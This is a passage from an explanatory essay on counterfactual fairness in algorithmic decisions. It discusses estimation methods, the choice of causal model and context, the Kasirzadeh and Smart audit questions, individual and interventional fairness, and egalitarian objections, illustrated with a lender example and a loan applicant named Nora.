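On artificial data with 10 to 40 variables, CF-ICG was between 0.7 and 2.9 percentage points less accurate than a classifier with no fairness constraint. Su and colleagues then used three real datasets. Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has 6,172 records, with reoffending as the outcome. ACSPublicCoverage has 205,458 records, with public health insurance as the outcome. The protected attribute is race for COMPAS and sex or gender for the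 others. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by unfairness, where zero is best:

| Classifier | Adult | COMPAS | ACSPublicCoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 78.7%, 0.193 | 68.3%, 0.232 | 78.4%, 0.247 |
| All except the protected attribute | 78.0%, 0.153 | 68.0%, 0.226 | 78.2%, 0.229 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 70.4%, 0.097 | 63.1%, 0.188 | 71.9%, 0.077 |
| CF-ICG | 75.3%, 0.043 | 65.2%, 0.048 | 74.8%, 0.037 |

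CF-ICG loses 3.1 to 3.6 points of accuracy and removes most of the measured unfairness. It is fairer and more accurate than the classifier that uses only definite non-descendants.

These unfairness scores depend on a randomly chosen causal graph. Nobody knows the true graph for the real datasets, so Su and colleagues drew one at random from the graphs compatible with the one they had learned. In addition, a classifier that uses only definite non-descendants should score zero if the graph is right, but it scored 0.077 to 0.188, which suggests errors somewhere in the estimates.

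CF-ICG's accuracy on Adult is also a concern. About 76 percent of people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less. A program that predicted this for everyone would be perfectly counterfactually fair, and on test data with the same mix it would be slightly more accurate than CF-ICG.

The bounds also seem to cover only uncertainty about the arrows. Our lender's score is a definite descendant of group membership, so k is zero and there is only one combination. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, even though different couplings give our applicant opposite verdicts.

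### The worst of two couplings

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, deal with the coupling directly. They state that without further assumptions about counterfactuals, nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness even with infinite data. They make these assumptions:

- We know which features the protected attribute may affect, though not how those features affect one another.
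- Among people with the same unaffected features, no hidden factor influences both the protected attribute and the affected features.
- Both groups include people with every combination of unaffected features.
- There is one affected feature, it is continuous, and within each group it always rises or always falls smoothly as a single background variable increases.

Under these assumptions, only two couplings are possible. Let F₀ and F₁ give the share of each group at or below a given value. Someone in group 0 with value m would have had one of two values in group 1:

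F₁⁻¹(F₀(m)) or F₁⁻¹(1 − F₀(m))

For our applicant, these are the additive and mirrored models. Her score of 0.6 is at about the 73rd percentile of group 0. In group 1, the 73rd percentile is 1.6 and the 27th is 0.4.

Ma and colleagues train two neural networks against each other to generate counterfactual features. The generator takes a person's record and produces the feature the person would have had in the other group. The discriminator receives the real and the generated feature and is trained to identify the real one. When the discriminator can no longer do better than chance, the generated features have the right distribution for the other group. The generator's starting values and the training procedure determine which of the two couplings it learns.

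They therefore train ten generators, and then train the classifier with a penalty equal to the average squared difference between its predictions for actual and invented records, using whichever generator makes this difference largest. They prove that the classifier's true unfairness is at most this worst-case penalty plus a term that depends on how far the invented features are from the true counterfactual ones. That term is zero if one of the generators has learned the right coupling.

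However, all ten training runs may end with the same coupling, and then the maximum doesn't cover the other one. If only one feature is affected, an auditor could avoid this risk by calculating both values from the formula. But several affected features allow a continuum of couplings, which ten generators can only sample.

Ma and colleagues argue that the choice hardly matters when the feature varies little among otherwise similar people, because the two solutions differ on average by at most twice its standard deviation. For our lender, the average difference is about 1.6 points, larger than the one-point gap between the groups. In the preprint's artificial datasets, the noise in the affected features has a variance of only 0.01, so the two couplings should give much more similar results there than for our lender. These datasets are therefore an easy test of protection against the wrong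 coupling.

On 101,570 simulated law school records with gender as the protected attribute, the method scored up to about 30 percent better than its competitors on a measure that subtracts unfairness from accuracy. On the real COMPAS data, its predictions were 67.5 percent accurate, compared with 66.4 percent for the official risk scores. The share of Black defendants wrongly labelled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend, fell from 42.0 to 35.2 percent, while the rate of missed reoffenders rose from 26.9 to 30.3 percent. The COMPAS results are useful, but they compare predictions with what defendants actually did, so they don't show whether any defendant would have received the same prediction as a member of another race.

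The classifier also doesn't use the protected attribute, on the grounds that including it could only make predictions less fair. That conflicts with Kusner and colleagues' red car example, where the insurer needed to know a driver's race to remove its influence. Because this method leaves out the protected attribute, it can't use our adjusted rule either.

### Which models are admissible

Every method in this section starts with a choice of which models to consider, and that choice can determine the verdict. A lender that considers only models in which people keep their ranks can say that its adjusted rule is fair in all of them. A critic who adds the mirrored model can correctly reply that the data don't determine whether the rule is fair, because that model fits the data too.

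Even the finding against the blind rule depends on an assumption. We derived the minimum of 34 percent by supposing that both groups have the same mix of backgrounds. Suppose instead that group membership has no effect on anyone's score, and that members of group 1 score one point higher on average because the group's weaker members tend not to apply. The lender's records would look exactly the same, but the results would be different:

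| Model | Decisions that would change, blind rule | Decisions that would change, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 34% | 0% |
| Mirrored | 66% | 100% |
| Group does not affect the score | 0% | 34% |

If all three models are admissible, the auditor can't reach a verdict on either rule. Randomly assigning people to groups would test the third model, but nobody can randomly assign race or sex. To exclude that model, the auditor needs evidence about who applies and why.

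Adding models also makes it harder to design an accurate classifier. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) studies the best accuracy possible under perfect counterfactual fairness, and how errors in the counterfactual estimates reduce both fairness and accuracy. Requiring fairness in every admissible model limits accuracy further, because a prediction can't rely on anything that would change with the protected attribute in any of them. The loss may be small if the unaffected features predict well. But if every useful feature might be an effect of the protected attribute, and the coupling is left open, only a constant or purely random prediction is certain to pass.

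Worst-case ranges are often too wide to be useful. To address this, *Beyond Bounds* (Kim, Cho and Lee, 2026) assigns prior probabilities to the models that fit the data and estimates the probability that a classifier is counterfactually fair. This gives an auditor an estimate even when the bounds leave the verdict undetermined, but the estimate depends on the prior.

The probability that no more than 5 percent of the adjusted rule's decisions would change depends on the prior. If every possible value of t, the share accepted in either group, is equally likely, the probability is 5 percent. If instead a person's two scores are jointly normal and every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, it is about 0.6 percent. Both priors seem neutral, and the lender's records give no reason to prefer one. Kim and colleagues present the probability as a supplement to worst-case bounds and say that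 an auditor should state the prior.

All the ranges for our lender also assume that the score changes with the group wherever the model implies that it would. If we hold the score fixed, the coupling no longer matters, and the blind rule passes and the adjusted rule fails under all three models. But this tests only whether the group affects the decision other than through the score.

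## Judging whether the chosen context can be justified

In the additive model, the blind rule is fair to our applicant only if the auditor holds her score fixed, and the adjusted rule is fair to her only if the auditor lets her score change with her group. A lender that uses the blind rule will want the score held fixed, while the applicant it rejected will want it to change. Unless one of them can justify that preference, there seems to be little reason to act on either verdict about fairness.

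We can set out this worry as an argument:

1. Whether a classifier is counterfactually fair to a person depends on whether a counterfactual statement about that person is true.
2. The same statement can be true in one context and false in another.
3. The data do not favour one context over the others.
4. Nothing else favours one either.
5. If nothing favours one context, the criterion gives no verdict.
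6. So the criterion gives no verdict.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that the criterion and the data alone give no verdict. Steps 4 and 5 lead to the stronger conclusion that auditors cannot use the criterion at all. Neither conclusion covers every case, because some verdicts are the same in every reasonable context. The woman who earns $95,000 gets her loan whether or not we let her salary change. Lewis made a similar point when he defended vague similarity. The argument applies to people like Nora, whose verdict depends on the context.

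Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, propose that a counterfactual condition is necessary for discrimination. Roughly, someone has discriminated against you only if they would have treated you differently as a member of another group. If they are right, the argument threatens not just one technical criterion but also ordinary accusations of discrimination that involve no software.

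### Whether the purpose of the inquiry fixes the context

The most obvious objection to step 4 is that an audit's purpose favours one context. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its program reads the entry for sex should change only that entry. A government that wants to know what unequal pay has cost women should let salaries change too.

Fields already differ in which paths between race and an outcome they count. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), causal definitions of fairness ignore back-door paths, which connect race to an outcome through a shared cause rather than through an effect of race, while definitions of health disparities include them. For example, if where people's ancestors lived influences both their race and their wealth, a health researcher would count the resulting difference in health as a disparity, but an auditor of causal fairness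 would leave it out. The researcher and the auditor don't disagree, because they want to know different things.

The law seems to offer the firmest purposes. In *Bostock*, precedent gave the majority a reason to hold attraction fixed. But legal tests can also be vague. Under one common American standard, a plaintiff has to identify a "similarly situated" person outside the protected group whom the employer treated better. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* quotes a federal appeals court that asked in 2019, "Just how 'similarly situated' must a plaintiff and her comparator(s) be?" For Nora, the standard doesn't specify whether the man must share her salary, her occupation or only her schooling. In *Can Normative Accounts of Discrimination Be Guided by Anti-discrimination Law?*, Dinur (2022) cites indeterminacy as a reason philosophers shouldn't base their moral accounts of discrimination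 on the law.

Remedying past injustice is an even less definite purpose. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose judging decisions by a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome being predicted. People in this world keep their actual race and sex, but some causal relationships are different. Kusner and colleagues instead change the person's group and keep the causal relationships.

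In our additive model, members of group 1 score one point higher than members of group 0 with the same background. To remove this effect, we have to give everyone the same equation, but there are at least two candidates:

| What the injustice was | Equation for everyone | Our applicant's score | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 lost a point it deserved | X = 1 + U | 1.6 | Accept |
| Group 1 gained a point it didn't deserve | X = U | 0.6 | Reject |

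So people can use the aim of remedying an injustice to choose a context only if they already have a view about what the injustice was. This is consistent with the position of Bothmann and his co-authors, who write that equality is "always the result of a normative stipulation" and want people outside machine learning to decide which attributes to protect and what makes two people equal for the task at hand.

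A purpose also can't determine the facts. A court can rule that Nora's salary should change with her sex, but its ruling can't make it true that she would have earned $62,000 rather than $57,000, or that the additive model rather than the mirrored one describes our applicant. If the facts remain unknown, the court can only assign the burden of proof, for instance by requiring the bank to show that its classifier is fair in every admissible model. The burden of proof then decides who loses.

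### The charge of circularity

The criterion may seem circular if we need a view about fairness to choose the context. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) argues that anyone who uses path-specific methods needs a normative theory of discrimination just to draw the causal diagram. For example, if we call the path through schooling fair because we think it is acceptable for lenders to reward schooling, the audit will find that a lender who rewards schooling is fair.

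Someone who doesn't know whether lenders may reward schooling can't find out by applying the criterion. This is a serious fault in a definition of fairness, but much less of one in a method for working out what our moral judgments imply. Such a method can be useful even though it takes those judgments from elsewhere, just as an accountant can usefully calculate a tax bill from a rate set by the legislature.

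The important question is how much we still have to find out after making the judgment. Suppose an auditor decides that the one-point gap between the groups comes from biased marking and shouldn't count against anyone. The auditor hasn't yet judged either of the lender's rules, but in the additive model this decision implies that the rule that ignores group membership is unfair and the rule that uses it is fair. Many people who accept the auditor's judgment would have guessed the opposite, so they learn something from the calculation. In *Bostock*, by contrast, the whole dispute was about which woman to compare with the fired man. A causal model would have added nothing, because once the justices had chosen the comparator there was nothing left to calculate.

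An auditor can also make the choice of context less suspect by announcing it before running the classifier and applying it to every classifier of the same kind. If a consultancy holds salary fixed for its clients and lets it vary for their competitors, we have good reason to ignore both results. These steps prevent the auditor from picking whichever context gives the desired verdict, though they don't show that the choice is right.

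Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, propose a way to separate the moral judgment from the rest of the model. They explain it with a bird that pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, it can be true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and, at a lower level of detail, that it pecked because the object was red. A function they call an "alignment" connects the two levels by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

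Mossé and colleagues treat race in a similar way, as a high-level variable made up of lower-level features and relations. An alignment for Nora would specify which combinations of ancestry, upbringing, appearance and name count as being Latina. Changing her race then means changing some of those features. This is their answer to the constitution objection, that we cannot change race separately from what makes it up. They agree that we can't, but regard this as an ordinary feature of abstraction, just as we can't change an object from red to blue without changing its shade.

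They also acknowledge that somebody still has to judge which comparison is relevant to discrimination. The alignment puts that judgment in one place, where others can challenge it on moral or factual grounds.

One of these challenges weakens step 3. In an acceptable alignment, every low-level way of making the same high-level change should have the same, or nearly the same, effect on the outcome. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but not at scarlet ones, "red" would be the wrong variable for explaining its behaviour. Suppose an auditor counts Nora as "not Latina" if either her surname or her upbringing is different. The bank would still refuse her with a different surname, but it would approve her with a different upbringing if that had raised her salary enough. This alignment fails because it lumps together two changes with different effects. The auditor has to separate them and say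 which one the audit is about. Evidence can therefore rule out some contexts as confused, but it can't show which of the remaining ones matters morally.

### What a verdict relative to a model is worth

Someone who rejects step 5 can say that a verdict doesn't need a favoured context as long as the context it relies on is stated. "The adjusted rule is counterfactually fair in the additive model when the score changes with the group" is true, and anyone can check it with a little algebra. A critic then knows what to dispute. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models on these grounds, as tools for making explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness.

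A verdict of counterfactual fairness can be easy to obtain. In the simplest case, any classifier that accepts both groups at the same rate is counterfactually fair in some model that fits the data. A lender with equal acceptance rates can therefore always find a model in which its classifier is fair. Before giving the verdict any weight, readers need to know why the auditor chose this model and whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result.

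Kasirzadeh and Smart provide a table of ten questions for this purpose. They regard every causal model as a "view from somewhere", so whoever uses one should describe where they stand. Suppose an auditor claims that the bank would have approved Nora if she had not been Latina. Here are Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions in shortened form, with answers that the auditor might give:

| Question | Possible answer for Nora |
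|---|---|
| What is race? | A social position that affects where people grow up, how schools treat them and what employers pay them |
| Why adopt this view? | Nora complains that unequal treatment kept her salary down, and changing only her surname would not address that |
| Whom did we consult about it? | Nora, a sociologist and researchers who study pay in her occupation |
| Do we use possible worlds or a causal model, and why? | A causal model, because we need to calculate a salary |
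| Would the other approach give a different answer? | Yes. The most similar applicant who isn't Latina also earns $40,000, and the bank refused her |
| What do we give up by choosing these situations as the similar ones? | Any finding about how the bank treats two people with identical files |
| What do we hold fixed, and does society have good reason to accept that? | Her age, her sex and the bank's rules, but not her salary, because we consider the pay gap unjust |
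| What do we lose by turning race into a variable? | Differences in nationality, language, skin colour and class |
| Does the way race works in society conflict with our assumptions? | Possibly. Race may have affected so much of her life that no background remains for us to hold fixed |
| Could our view of race cause harm? | Readers may mistake the lower salary for evidence about Latina workers' ability |

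The bank can now object to particular answers. It might accept the salary estimate but deny that a lender is responsible for what employers pay. Nora might reply that she still has no house. They would then be arguing about who should bear the cost of unequal pay, which is a moral question and a more useful one than whether the system is "counterfactually fair".

The table includes a question about whether the answer would change if we switched from a causal model to possible worlds, however, but none about whether it would change if we switched to another causal model. For our loan applicant, replacing the additive model with the mirrored one reverses both verdicts. An auditor should therefore add an eleventh question about which other equations fit the data. Suppose those equations put Nora's salary anywhere from $57,000 to $66,000. The bank's threshold is $60,000, so the auditor would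 have to withdraw the claim that the bank would have approved her and report that the question is open.

An auditor can also fill in every row of Kasirzadeh and Smart's table honestly and still have chosen a convenient view of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart remain doubtful about the whole approach and think that counterfactuals about social categories can create more problems than they solve. Their table is best understood as a minimum requirement for an audit report.

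### Whether rival criteria avoid the problem

We might accept that counterfactual fairness needs moral judgments from outside and still prefer it if its rivals need them too. Individual fairness is a good test, since it makes no explicit use of counterfactuals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012 as a precise version of the principle that we should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, it requires

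D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, Mx and My are the probabilities of each decision for them, and D measures how different those probabilities are.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with nearly identical grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant, the distance between them might be only 0.01. A program that gives one a 90 percent chance of admission and the other 70 percent is then unfair, because its treatment of them differs by 0.2. But this verdict depends on the judgment that a college shouldn't consider wealth, and the formula doesn't supply that judgment.

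Fleisher then compares two universities. The first uses a program that prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its similarity measure might treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as close to a Black applicant with 1250. For each university, we can choose a similarity measure under which it satisfies individual fairness. Most people think the second policy is at least less unfair than the first, but they can't get that judgment from the idea of similarity. Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness, because "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone says which cases are alike.

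This closely matches our problem, as the lender example shows. We can look for a member of group 1 at distance zero from our applicant and check whether each rule treats the two alike.

| What makes people similar | Similar member of group 1 | Blind rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same score | Scores 0.6 | Rejects both | Accepts only our applicant |
| The same distance above their group's average | Scores 1.6 | Accepts only the other person | Accepts both |

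Changing the similarity measure reverses both verdicts, just as changing what we hold fixed did. But a lender that chooses the second measure doesn't have to claim that our applicant would have scored 1.6 in group 1. It only has to argue that people who are equally far above their group's average deserve the same decision. Individual fairness therefore avoids the untestable equations, though the lender then needs a moral argument for the whole measure. With a causal model, it could instead point out that the two people share the same background, if the model is right.

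Kusner and colleagues describe a way to combine the two criteria, in which people count as similar if they have the same values for the variables that a counterfactually fair predictor uses. This gives the similarity measure a justification but brings back the doubts about the equations.

Fleisher raises two more difficulties that also apply to counterfactual audits, such as when an auditor asks a panel which man is most like Nora. First, some researchers ask people to judge who is similar and average the answers, which removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. Second, some values may have no common scale, and then no single distance can represent them all.

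The choice of context may still be harmful, even if rival definitions of fairness require similar choices. Demographic parity requires fewer of them, since an auditor can compare acceptance rates without a similarity measure or a causal model, though someone still has to decide which groups to compare and whether equal rates are the right goal. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness and should be one tool among several, and the same seems right for counterfactual fairness.

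### Stopping at effects that experiments can test

The remaining option is to avoid step 1 by using a criterion that makes no claims about what would have happened to a particular person. Dawid's view that causal analysis should stop at interventions points in this direction. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, work with a criterion of this kind that Salimi and colleagues proposed in 2019. The auditor first lists the admissible attributes, X_ad, through which the protected attribute may fairly influence the decision. Strength might be admissible for a construction job, although sex affects it. A predictor is interventionally fair if, for all values,

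P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

Here do(A = a) means that we intervene to give everyone the value a. We compare two populations, so we don't have to pair an actual person with a counterfactual one. According to Zuo and colleagues, we can test this criterion with ordinary data, whereas we need the full causal model to test counterfactual fairness. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

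Under these assumptions, our lender gets the same results in the additive and mirrored models. The reversed rule accepts members of group 0 with scores above 0 and members of group 1 with scores below 1.

| Admissible attributes | Blind rule | Adjusted rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails (accepts 16% and 50%) | Passes (50% and 50%) | Passes (50% and 50%) |
| The score | Passes | Fails | Fails |

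Replacing counterfactuals with interventions removes the doubts about coupling, because the choice of equation no longer matters. But the auditor still has to choose what to hold fixed, including whether the score is admissible, and changing that decision about the score reverses all three verdicts.

*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* explains that interventional criteria describe a whole population or its average member. Kusner and colleagues' objection therefore applies to them, since opposite effects on individuals can cancel out in an average. The reversed rule passes when nothing is admissible, even though it is unfair to every applicant in the additive model. Kusner and colleagues write that "society should not be satisfied in pursuing only counterfactually-free guarantees".

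A follower of Dawid can reasonably answer that the reversed rule wouldn't change a single decision in the mirrored model, and that no experiment can show which model is right. The objection shows that a classifier can pass a test based on averages and still be unfair to individuals, but it doesn't give us a way to find out whether this has happened.

We can detect some of the hidden cases by testing smaller groups. Suppose a rule accepts only the younger half of group 0 and only the older half of group 1, and that group membership doesn't affect age. The overall rates are equal, but among younger applicants the rule accepts everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. An auditor who tests each age band separately will notice this without making any claim about individuals. The test doesn't help with the reversed rule, because the lender records no feature that group membership doesn't affect.

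Dividing applicants by their scores instead would be a mistake. Kusner and colleagues point out that members of different groups with the same score have different backgrounds. Even a counterfactually fair predictor can therefore treat them differently, which would wrongly look like discrimination.

An auditor who doubts every available equation has good reason to report interventional results first, since other people can check them. But someone who complains of unfair treatment usually wants to know about their own case, which can't be judged from these results.

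### The egalitarian objection

Suppose now that we knew every counterfactual for certain, and that all of them had the same truth value in every context. Egalitarians could still object that counterfactual fairness tests for the wrong thing. They disagree among themselves about what fairness requires:

- Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may apply and that the most qualified applicant succeeds.
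- Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone has had a sufficient chance to become qualified.
- Luck egalitarianism holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own.

A classifier can be counterfactually fair and still violate the second and third of these principles. For example, a bank might lend only to people who took a bookkeeping course at school, when half the schools in the area didn't offer one. If group membership had no effect on which school anyone attended, the bank's decision about each applicant would be the same had they belonged to a different group, whatever we hold fixed and whichever admissible equations we use. But the bank would still reject half the applicants for lacking a course they never had a chance to take.

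A fair decision can also violate the criterion. Suppose a Welsh council needs a clerk who speaks Welsh, and every applicant could have taken a free course at school. The successful applicant skipped the course because her family spoke Welsh at home. If she had been of a different ethnic origin and had still skipped it, she wouldn't have learned the language or got the job, so the council has violated counterfactual fairness with respect to ethnic origin. But the other applicants had a real opportunity to learn Welsh, so a supporter of substantive equality of opportunity need not object.

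Kusner and colleagues could respond to the bookkeeping case as they did to the case of the mother's race, by blaming the list of protected attributes. If we add the applicant's school to the list, the bank's rule fails as it should. But to apply this remedy in general, we would have to list every advantage people don't choose, which would leave a lender few useful features to consider.

Even a complete list wouldn't satisfy all luck egalitarians. Suppose a relief fund divides money between two flooded farms to save as much of the harvest as possible. The best division turns out to be half each, which leaves the two families equally well off. If one family had inherited better soil, the fund would have given that family more. Nobody chooses the soil they inherit, so the fund fails the counterfactual test. But many luck egalitarians object only to unequal outcomes, so they would have no objection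 to this division.

The criterion is still useful despite these cases. Beigang, who also denies that it is necessary for fairness, compared it with his own proposal across several causal structures and found that the two disagreed about only one. Loi and colleagues' claim is compatible with Beigang's denial. Even if every act of discrimination involves dependence on someone's group, a decision can depend on group without being unfair, as the Welsh council's did. The criterion suits an auditor who wants to know whether a protected attribute made a difference to a decision, but finding out whether the bank's applicants had a fair chance to qualify requires knowing which schools taught bookkeeping.
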